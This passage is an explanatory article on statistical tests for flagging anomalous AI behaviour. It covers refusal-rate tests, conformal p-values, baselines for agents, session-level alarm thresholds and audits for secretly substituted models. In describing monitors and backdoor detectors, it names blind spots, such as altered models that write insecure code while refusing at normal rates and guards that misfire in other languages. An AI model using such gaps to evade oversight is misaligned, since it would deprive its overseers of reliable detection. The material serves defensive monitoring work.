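# Statistical methods for flagging anomalous AI behaviour and their error rates

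## What a statistical flag is and the two ways it errs

A statistical flag is the decision to call an AI system's behaviour anomalous because a normally behaving system would be unlikely to produce it. The behaviour may be one answer from a chatbot, a model's answers as a whole after an update, or a stream of activity watched for months. The method is ordinary hypothesis testing. A tester describes normal behaviour in numbers, observes the system, and calculates how often a normal system would do something at least as odd.

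Language models need statistical treatment because they generate text partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often that happens. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed at least once in the twenty runs. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, 5 to 12% of prompts got different verdicts across seeds. Larsen attributes the variation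 at temperature 0 to rounding in the graphics processors and noise in the language model that judged the answers. A large commercial system answering ordinary questions will also vary randomly, but the percentages will differ because Larsen tested small models on harmful prompts.

A normal model sometimes behaves oddly and an altered one usually behaves normally, so a single answer is seldom enough to tell which model produced it.

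### The parts of a test

This hypothetical example, which later sections reuse, shows how a statistical flag works. A model normally refuses 2% of harmless prompts. A tester draws 500 harmless prompts at random from a large pool, sends each one once, and counts the refusals.

The 2% is invented but realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 2.3% for the open-weight model Beam on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 2.7% and 4.3% for two comparable models. The rate depends heavily on the prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models refuse 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of needless refusals, and 15.2 to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. On another set of prompts in the same paper,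 a separate filter run by the provider blocked 17.4% of requests to the model Opus 5, and the model itself wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. A tester therefore has to choose the prompts and define a refusal before a rate of 2% can be interpreted.

The *null hypothesis* is the statement that the system is behaving normally, made precise enough to give probabilities: here, that the refusal rate is still 2%. The *alternative hypothesis* describes what the tester fears, for instance that the rate has risen to 4%. The *test statistic* is the single number on which the decision rests, here the count of refusals. If the null hypothesis is true, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k refusals is

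P(k) = C(500, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(500−k),

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 500. The average is 10 refusals, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 3.1.

Next, before looking at the data, the tester fixes a *rejection region*, the set of values that will trigger a flag. Suppose this is "16 or more refusals". Adding up P(k) from 16 to 500 gives a *false positive rate* of 4.7%, which is the share of normal cases that the test flags. Flagging a normal case is called a type I error, and letting an anomalous case pass is a type II error. The share of anomalous cases that pass is the *miss rate*, and the test's *power* is one minus the miss rate. If the true refusal rate has risen to 4%, the count reaches 16 about 85% of the time, so the power is about 85% and the miss rate about 15%.

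A test's power depends on the anomaly it is meant to detect. The same test has 43% power against a rise to 3% and more than 99% power against a rise to 6%. A report of "85% power" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the size of the change.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Sixteen refusals give a p-value of 0.047, twenty give 0.003 and thirteen give 0.21. Gureckis Lab's textbook chapter *Hypothesis testing* also describes the p-value as the smallest false positive rate a tester would have to tolerate to raise the flag. Both 16 and 20 refusals lead to a flag, and the p-value shows how far each result is past the threshold.

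This flexibility is easy to abuse. If a tester sees 15 refusals (p-value 0.081) and only then decides that a 10% false positive rate is acceptable, they are no longer running the test they announced.

### Moving the boundary

The 5% in the example is a convention with little behind it. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which presents the American Statistical Association's position of 2016, repeat a colleague's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and that journals use it because colleges taught it. Any other boundary is open to the tester, at a price:

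| Flag at this many refusals or more | False positive rate (true rate 2%) | Miss rate (true rate 4%) | Power (true rate 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13.3% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| 15 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 15.1% | 84.9% |
| 17 | 2.6% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| 18 | 1.3% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 46.8% | 53.2% |

*Constructed example: 500 prompts, exact binomial probabilities.*

Raising the boundary from 16 to 20 cuts false positives by a factor of fifteen and triples the misses. With 500 prompts, no change of boundary lowers both error rates, but using more prompts can. With 1,000 prompts and a boundary of 30, the false positive rate is about 2% and the miss rate about 4%. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025), which develops a test for comparing language models' answers, defines the general property, consistency, as power that approaches 100% against every alternative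 as the sample grows.

Where to put the boundary depends on how bad each kind of error is. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) compares the choice to setting the number of judges' votes needed for a conviction. How bad it is to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and on the danger of released criminals, and mathematics can only show how to control the two risks. For an AI system, a false alarm might lead to a needless investigation, while a miss might leave an altered model in service. The balance also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly anomalous.

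Neyman and Pearson described a statistical test as a rule of behaviour. In their account, someone who follows the rule will not be wrong too often in the long run, but learns nothing certain about the individual case.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Rejection regions with the same false positive rate can differ a good deal in power. In one example, Neyman and Pearson test the spread of a normal distribution with a known mean, using five observations and a false positive rate of 1%. If the true spread is double the expected one, a test based on deviations from the known mean misses the change 42% of the time. A test based on deviations from the sample average, which many people would use out of habit, misses it 49% of the time.

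The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies which results a test should flag to have the highest power at a given false positive rate. They are the results whose likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed cut-off. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability under the alternative hypothesis divided by its probability under the null hypothesis.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio region with any other region that has the same false positive rate. Removing the results they share leaves two remainders that are equally probable under the null hypothesis. Every result left in the likelihood-ratio region has a ratio at or above the cut-off, and every result left in the other region has a ratio at or below it. The first remainder is therefore at least as probable as the second under the alternative, so the other region cannot have more power.

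For the constructed example, with k refusals, the likelihood ratio of 4% against 2% is

2^k × (0.96/0.98)^(500−k).

Each further refusal multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2.04, so flagging high ratios is the same as flagging high counts. The region "16 or more" is therefore the most powerful one for its false positive rate. The ratio also rises with the count for any other alternative rate above 2%, so the same region is most powerful against a rise to 3% or to 10%.

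That case is favourable because the tester knew what to count and whether it would rise or fall. Suppose instead that someone has removed the model's safety training, and it now refuses only 1% of harmless prompts. The region "16 or more" will flag this model less than once in 10,000 tests, far less often than it flags a normal one. The best region for detecting this change is at the low end, and no single region is best for detecting both rises and falls. Neyman and Pearson found the same for the mean of a normal distribution. Or suppose that the altered model refuses as often as before but writes insecure code. Its refusal count then has the same distribution as a normal model's, so the test's power equals its false positive rate, 4.7%.

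The lemma thus needs two fully specified hypotheses, but someone looking for anomalies usually has only the null. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searching particle-physics data for unexpected signals, states that when the alternative is a family of possible anomalies, no classifier is the most powerful against all of them.

Detectors for unknown anomalies have no specified alternative to test against, so they assume one, often implicitly. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) shows that flagging the results that are rarest in normal data is the most powerful test if anomalies are spread evenly over the whole range of possible values. According to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), many classic detectors assume this even spread. There is no particular reason to expect it of anomalies from an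 altered language model. Anyone judging such a detector should ask which anomalies it would catch, since its power cannot be computed for "anomalies in general".

### Two misreadings

Suppose the count is exactly 16, with a p-value of 0.047. This p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model is normal, so it cannot be read as a 4.7% chance that the model is normal.

The likelihood ratio shows how far off the reading can be. A count of exactly 16 has a probability of 2.1% if the refusal rate is 2% and 6.5% if it is 4%, so the result is only about three times as probable from the altered model. A tester who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the normal model a probability of about 25%, five times the p-value. If alterations are rare, that probability is higher. For the same reason, a 5% false positive rate does not mean that 5% of flags are false. *Statistical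 tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this error in its list of 25 misinterpretations.

The other misreading is to treat a flag, or a very small p-value, as a measure of how large or harmful the change is. A p-value depends on both the size of the change and the amount of data. In a made-up example, 2,200 refusals in 100,000 prompts, where 2,000 were expected, give a p-value below one in 100,000, although the rate has risen only from 2% to 2.2%. Fifteen refusals in 500 prompts, 50% more than expected, do not reach the boundary for a flag.

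Judging the size of an anomaly requires an estimate of the rate. Sixteen refusals in 500 is a rate of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range built so that 95% of such ranges contain the true rate) from about 2% to about 5%. A count of refused harmless prompts is little help in judging harm, because a rise may only annoy users, and a model that has learned to leak passwords might refuse no more of these prompts than before.

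The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers 55 studies with thousands of participants and finds that both errors are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

Greenland and colleagues warn that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including those about how the tester collected the data. Sixteen refusals may mean that the model has changed, that this month's prompts were harder, or that someone updated the program that labels refusals, and finding out which takes separate work.

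### Three questions that need different tests

To test whether an output is unusual, the tester compares one new case with a record of normal ones. The null hypothesis is that the new case comes from the same source as the record. The usual method gives each case an anomaly score and flags those whose p-value falls below a threshold.

The question *Has this model changed?* concerns the whole distribution of answers, since a model can change without producing a single unusual output. In the constructed example, each refusal looks like any other, and only the number of refusals reveals the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers a customer who can reach a model only through its API, the interface for sending requests, and must decide from the answers whether the model's parameters are the same at two points in time.

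AI providers do not always announce changes to their services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 API endpoints at ten providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two of the providers said they could not share details. Without confirmation from providers, an outside tester cannot tell how many of the 37 flags were correct.

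A tester who repeats the 500-prompt test every day will eventually flag a normal model, because each repetition brings another chance of a false positive. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, an older branch of statistics. The observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the tester needs a rule for deciding when to raise the flag. The two errors are now raising it before the change and raising it late, so the tester weighs the frequency of false flags against the delay in catching a real change.

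## Deciding what counts as normal

The 500-prompt test relied on the assumption that a normal model refuses 2% of harmless prompts. Before running such a test, someone has to choose the behaviour to score, the scorer, the prompts, and the recorded behaviour that represents "normal", called the *baseline sample*. The test's false positive rate holds only for normal behaviour as defined by these choices.

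### Behaviour, scorer and prompts

A tester should start with the harm they are worried about and look for something countable that would change with it, because counting refusals, for example, cannot detect insecure code.

The scorer turns each piece of behaviour into a number. It may be a rule, such as a search for "I can't help with that", a classifier trained on labelled examples, or another language model acting as a judge. A rule gives the same result every time but misses refusals phrased in unexpected ways. A judge model handles varied phrasing better but adds noise. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, which also counts borderline answers as harmful, finds a higher rate of harm in the same model. The tester therefore needs to score the baseline and the new behaviour with the same version of the same scorer.

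The rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

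Curated prompts are convenient because testers can reuse them, but they may differ a lot from what users type. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. Kaur notes that this shows a gap from ordinary use, and that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Even so, a tester who sets a threshold on curated prompts cannot assume the same false positive rate on live traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safety training, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate on new kinds of harmless traffic.

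### Exchangeability

Testing new cases against a baseline sample relies on an assumption called *exchangeability*. If the system is normal, shuffling the new cases among the baseline cases should not change their joint distribution. Suppose a tester has anomaly scores for 99 normal conversations and scores a new one. If all 100 are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new conversation is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1% chance of the highest score. The tester does not need to know how the scores are distributed to calculate this.

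A change in users, tasks or languages can shift the normal rate of a behaviour even when the model stays the same. In a constructed example, a model refuses 1.5% of harmless English prompts and 6.5% of those in other languages. With 90% of prompts in English, the overall refusal rate is 2%. If the English share falls to 70%, the overall rate rises to 3%, and a test that flags 16 or more refusals in 500 prompts will flag the unchanged model 43% of the time.

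*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger failure in an alarm that scores AI agents' replies by text similarity. For each of two models, Luna and Sol, the alarm's threshold flagged none of 192 calibration replies. On legitimate requests with new templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 Luna replies (7.8%) and 69 of 192 Sol replies (35.9%). If the replies are independent, the true rate during calibration could have been up to about 1.5%, so chance does not explain the increase. Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

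*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) gives cleaner evidence on the effect of language alone, because it translates the same requests. The guards are models that check an agent's steps and block suspicious ones. In 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language, translation significantly changed the false positive rate (the share of harmless steps blocked) or the share of attacks caught. For Nemotron 3.5 30B-A3B, a mid-sized guard, the false positive rate rose by 4.7 percentage points in German and 5.0 in Amharic. For some smaller guards, it rose in one language and fell in another.

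The task has a similar effect on *SpecGuard* (2026), which detects backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour). Its score is the share of a helper model's proposed tokens that the main model accepts. On normal prompts, this share is high for structured tasks and lower and more variable for open-ended summaries. Average scores on triggered prompts were well below the normal scores in all four domains tested. The detector therefore still worked when the task changed, but it needed a different threshold.

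Some scorers depend on the monitored model itself, such as probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how the false positive rate changes when the model is updated but the probe and threshold stay fixed, and how much of the new rate is explained by shifts in the mean and spread of harmless scores. In a constructed example with normally distributed scores, a threshold set for 1% false positives lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4%. If it also widens the spread by a fifth, the rate becomes 6.4%.

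The remedy is to compare each case with similar ones. A tester can draw the baseline from recent traffic, or record each case's language and task and compare, for example, English coding requests only with other English coding requests. Matching works only for differences that the tester thought to record.

### Baselines for AI agents

Agents, which use software to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, are harder to match in this way. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, an agent may choose steps that nobody specified and open systems that the person who assigned the task does not use. To judge whether this behaviour is abnormal, a security team may need to know what the agent was assigned and whose permissions it used. One software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where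 the team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security products, published survey figures on baselines for AI agents. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at it. Roughly half of respondents kept any baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. According to IT Brew, the survey covered 525 professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, slightly below Geller's figure.

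In the same survey, 87% of respondents said that baselining in general was mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisation. Respondents rated their own organisations, so the survey measures security teams' confidence in their baselines, not how good the baselines are. Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the survey's results.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Because sampling is random, testers often send each prompt several times. The answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so each extra answer adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. Statisticians call this *clustering*. Kaur gives the usual correction, the design effect:

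design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

In a constructed example, a tester wants to know whether a model has begun to add disclaimers to more than its normal 30% of answers. The baseline and the new sample each contain 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and the two samples use different prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so each set of 1,000 answers is as informative as about 149 independent ones. More answers per prompt would hardly help, because even an unlimited number from 50 prompts would be no more informative than about 167 independent answers.

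If the tester treats all 1,000 answers as independent, they calculate a standard error of 2.05 percentage points for the difference between the two samples. A one-sided test with a nominal 5% false positive rate then flags any rise above 3.4 points. The real standard error is 5.3 points, so the test flags a normal model about 26% of the time.

The 26% applies because the two samples use different prompts, and one set may happen to attract more disclaimers. Sending the same 50 prompts both times removes this source of error. A paired test then subtracts each prompt's baseline rate from its new rate and analyses the 50 differences. The standard error falls to 1.7 points, and flagging rises of 2.8 points or more gives a false positive rate of about 5%. The result covers only those 50 prompts, and the model may have changed on others.

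Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions. He also measured the effect of clustering, where several questions share a text or are translations of one another, in real tests of Anthropic models. Accounting for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test; 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test; and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. With ratios of that size, a one-sided test that ignored the clusters would have a false positive rate of about 29%, 19% and 7% respectively, instead of the nominal 5%.

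Standard errors adjusted for clustering can still be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and puts the actual false positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8 to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of computing intervals on simulated clustered questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters achieved the right coverage at every sample size. The corrected test in the constructed example uses 50 prompts, so its false positive rate is only roughly 5%.

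### One null hypothesis, many configurations

Providers can run the same model at different temperatures, on different hardware and with different serving software, and each choice may alter the answers. A null hypothesis that covers several of these configurations is *composite*. The threshold has to keep the false positive rate low under each one, so the configuration with the most extreme normal results sets the threshold.

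Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts on one kind of server and 2.5% on another. Flagging the model when it refuses at least 16 of 500 prompts gives a false positive rate of 4.7% on the first server and 19% on the second. To bring the second rate down to 5%, the tester has to raise the threshold to 19. The rate on the first server then drops below 1%, and the power to detect a rise to 4% refusals falls from 85% to 62%.

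*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for customers who pay for a named model through an API. A provider could save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. The customer sees only the text, which also varies among honest providers because they use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default instructions (system prompts). The null hypothesis is that the advertised model wrote the responses under at least one legitimate configuration.

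The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and sends 200 prompts, once each, so repeated answers are not a problem. The copy supplies a score for each response:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprisal (negative log probability) of the token at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the expected value and variance of the surprisal at that position. A high z means that the text is unusually improbable under the advertised model.

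A higher temperature makes a whole batch more surprising, while a substitute model adds a few responses that stand out. The auditor therefore recomputes the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which they sum closest to zero. This removes most of the shift shared by the whole batch. The test statistic is the number of responses whose z is still above 3.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated responses from their own copy under 16 to 19 configurations and simulated 2,000 honest audits for each. They calculated the 95th percentile of the count for each configuration and used the largest of these values as the threshold. The threshold was between 5 and 8 responses, depending on the model and type of request. If z followed a standard normal distribution exactly, an honest batch of 200 would contain about 0.3 such responses on average.

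By construction, the false positive rate is at most about 5% for every configuration in the pool, but a real provider may use a configuration outside the pool. Mei and colleagues therefore collected responses from 26 "plain" honest endpoints whose exact settings they did not know, 17 serving the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They simulated 4,000 audits from each endpoint's responses.

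| Model and type of request | Flag above this count | Highest false positive rate at any plain endpoint | Power when 10% of responses come from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short replies | 7 | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, ordinary use | 5 | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, short replies | 8 | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, ordinary use | 5 | 6.9% | 100% |

*Audits of 200 requests. Power is for the main substitute tested with each model.*

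One Gemma endpoint exceeded the intended 5%, though it stayed under the 10% limit that Mei and colleagues set for real endpoints. Most of the others were close to zero. Endpoints were counted as honest based on the providers' own descriptions and a short check that the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. If a provider lied about its model and the test missed it, the result would therefore have counted as a correct pass.

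The result also depends on which configurations are in the pool. Qwen's developer appears to apply a repetition penalty on its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalty settings from the pool, the test flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies.

Ten other endpoints were "special": they compressed the model's weights to about four bits each, added their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's temperature setting. One Qwen endpoint adds a system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with ordinary use. The test flagged a Gemma endpoint with all three features in 52.5% of audits with ordinary use, and it almost never flagged four-bit Qwen endpoints. Whether these flags are false depends on what the customer expects from a model sold under the advertised name. A customer who accepts hidden system prompts as normal should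 add them to the pool, which may raise the threshold.

A wide null hypothesis can leave a test with no power. Two earlier tests, recalibrated on the same pool, detected none of the 10% substitutions with short replies. Without the temperature adjustment, API-TAIL also had zero power in three of the four settings. With the adjustment, its power to detect an older Qwen release served from the developer's own platform was still at most 7% in ordinary use, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the responses replaced.

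### How much change to tolerate

With enough data, a test of "no change at all" flags even trivial differences, such as the earlier rise from 2% to 2.2% in 100,000 prompts. A tester can avoid this by writing a *tolerance*, a stated amount of acceptable change, into the null hypothesis.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the refusal rate is at most 2.5%. This is again a composite null, and its worst case is a rate of exactly 2.5%. With 500 prompts, the boundary is 19 refusals, as it was for the two servers. With 100,000 prompts, the boundary is about 2,580, so a model that refuses 2,200 of them is not flagged, but a model that now refuses 3% will almost certainly be flagged.

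Ordinary variation in a model's behaviour gives a natural lower limit for the tolerance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares the toxicity of Llama 3's answers with that of several fine-tuned versions. The smallest tolerance it uses is 0.0038, the measured distance between Llama 3's behaviour and that of the same model with different sampling settings. The test detected every fine-tuned version at low tolerances, but its power fell as the tolerance approached a version's true distance from Llama 3.

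The largest tolerance in that experiment, 0.076, was the distance to a version of the model tuned to refuse less. A tester who allowed that much change would treat such a model as normal. An average can also hide a change concentrated in one topic. If refusals rise by half a percentage point, the model may be slightly more cautious everywhere, or it may now refuse every question on a topic that makes up 0.5% of the prompts.

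## Setting an alarm threshold for single outputs and sessions

A tester who has a baseline sample and a scorer still has to decide which scores are high enough to flag. The usual method is to use only a score's rank among the baseline scores, because its raw value is hard to interpret. A judge model's score of 0.8, for example, is not a probability, and nobody knows in advance how often normal behaviour scores that high.

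### The conformal p-value

Suppose the baseline contains n normal cases and a higher score means odder behaviour. The *conformal p-value* of a new case is

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

If 11 of 999 baseline scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. A tester would flag the case at a 5% threshold but not at a 1% threshold.

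To prove that this p-value is valid, assume that the new case is normal and exchangeable with the baseline, and that no scores tie. Rank all n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. The new case is equally likely to have any rank, as in the earlier example of 99 conversations. If its rank is r, exactly r − 1 baseline scores are higher, so p = r/(n + 1). The p-value is at most α exactly when r is at most α(n + 1). The probability of that is α(n + 1), rounded down, divided by n + 1, which is never more than α. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make false positives rarer.

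The proof holds for any scorer. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove the same for the wider family of conformal methods, which attach error guarantees to any predictive model. They still call the choice of score function the most important decision a user makes. A scorer that returned random numbers would also give valid p-values, but at a 5% threshold it would flag 5% of normal cases and only 5% of anomalous ones.

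The scorer must not have been trained on the baseline cases. If it was, it will usually score them as less anomalous than new normal cases, so the new cases will rank too high. Testers therefore split their normal data, training the scorer on one part and ranking new cases against the other. Overlaps are easy to miss. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of alarms based on models' internal activity, found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a public data set on refusals also appeared in that data set's training portion. It reported separate results for the other 762.

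The size of the baseline limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 baseline cases, no behaviour can have a p-value below 0.001, however extreme it is. With 50 cases, the minimum is about 0.02, so a test at the 1% level never flags anything. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) reports experiments on six image data sets in which tests at the 1% level, with a baseline of at most 50 checked images, detected no outliers.

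Coarse scores cause the same problem. If a judge model scores behaviour from 1 to 10 and gives 6% of normal cases a 10, even a 10 has a p-value of about 0.06. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports this problem with a 10% target for a monitor that warns when an AI agent's task is going wrong. In 25 of 48 experimental runs, the monitor never raised an alert, because too many successful tasks had reached the highest risk level. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties, but which tied cases get flagged is then random.

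### When the baseline is unlucky

The guarantee holds on average over the baseline samples the tester might have drawn. In practice, a tester draws one baseline and uses it for thousands of new cases. If that baseline happens to contain few high-scoring cases, the threshold will be too low for every new case.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact distribution of the false positive rate across baseline samples, assuming independent cases and scores without ties. With n baseline cases and a p-value threshold of α, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For example, with a 5% threshold and 99 baseline cases, the false positive rate averages 5% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and roughly one baseline sample in ten gives a rate above 8%. With 999 cases, the standard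 deviation falls to 0.7 points.

Strict thresholds need larger baselines, because the relative spread of the false positive rate depends on n × α, roughly the number of baseline cases beyond the threshold. Bates and colleagues point out that a test at 1% may well have a false positive rate above 1.5% even with 1,600 baseline cases.

The tester can also get a guarantee for the baseline in hand by choosing a small probability δ, such as 10%, and adjusting the p-values upwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the baseline, the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold simultaneously.

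The adjustment works because, if the tester flags everything above the i-th highest of n baseline scores, the false positive rate behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Bates and colleagues find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that all n sorted numbers stay at or below their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. They replace the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. For 1,000 baseline cases and a δ of 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. This reduces power somewhat, but the guarantee holds even if the tester compares many thresholds on the baseline scores before choosing one.

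A tester who needs only one target rate, fixed in advance, can use a simpler calculation by setting the threshold at the highest of m baseline scores. The true false positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m scores fell below the top 5% of normal scores, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability drops below 5% when m reaches 59, so Gao gives 59 normal cases as the minimum for certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence. Certifying a 1% rate takes 299. The cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as future normal cases, which is a stronger requirement than exchangeability.

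Using the same baseline for several new cases also makes their p-values positively correlated, which invalidates some ways of combining them. Fisher's method, for example, adds up −2 log p over a batch of cases to test whether the batch contains any anomaly. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the baseline is large and the batch is three times its size, a nominal 5% Fisher test has a false positive rate of 20.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which decides which of many cases to flag, still works with conformal p-values.

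### Why sessions need their own threshold

An agent may take dozens of steps in one session, and each step gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If a normal session has 50 independent steps and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Real steps are rarely independent. Gao notes that, without any assumption about how steps depend on each other, the rate per session can be anywhere from the rate per step to that rate multiplied by the number of steps. In this example, the range is 1% to 50%, and measuring the rate per step more precisely would not narrow it.

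One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target false-alarm rate for a session by the number of steps. Testing each of 50 steps at 0.1% keeps the session's rate at or below 5% however the steps depend on one another, but a p-value that small requires at least 999 baseline cases. The correction is also stricter than necessary when errors tend to occur together. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, used it on language models that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. With a target of 10% for an error at either stage, the average error rate was 7.3%.

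Treating the whole session as one case is usually better. The tester scores each normal session by its highest step score and ranks a new session's highest score among these. By the rank argument above, if the sessions are exchangeable, a new normal session's maximum is equally likely to have any rank. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies this method to robot-control models and justifies it with the same argument. Steps within a session may depend on one another in any way because only complete sessions need to be exchangeable, as *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) states for AI agents that use tools. The monitor can also work live, raising the alarm at the first step above the threshold, because later steps cannot lower the session's maximum.

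The baseline now consists of sessions, so 10,000 steps from 200 sessions count as 200 cases. In an experiment with browser agents, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for setting the threshold. Certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29 cases, so his procedure set no threshold.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a session. Gao's general rule is to choose the unit for which an alarm takes up someone's time. In one experiment, he therefore counted ten attempts at the same task as one session, to represent a system that retries. A baseline of single attempts would set the threshold too low for such a system. Long sessions also offer more chances of a high score, so the baseline needs the same mix of session lengths as live traffic.

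A single threshold may also work poorly for parts of a session if normal scores change as the work proceeds. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes a threshold that varies over time. It follows the average normal score, with a margin based on the spread of normal scores at each moment. A conformal ranking of whole sessions determines how high the threshold is overall.

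Tests of single steps still help find where a session went wrong. A failed task may contain many good steps, so *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal p-values to label each step of an agent's household task as succeeding or failing.

### Two ways to choose the threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two procedures for setting a session threshold. After each step, a separate model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ. Here low estimates are suspicious, so a session's lowest estimate determines whether the monitor flags it. Raising λ catches more unsafe sessions but also flags more safe ones.

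Under *conformal risk control*, the tester takes n sessions known to be safe and chooses the highest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × (share of these sessions flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target rate.

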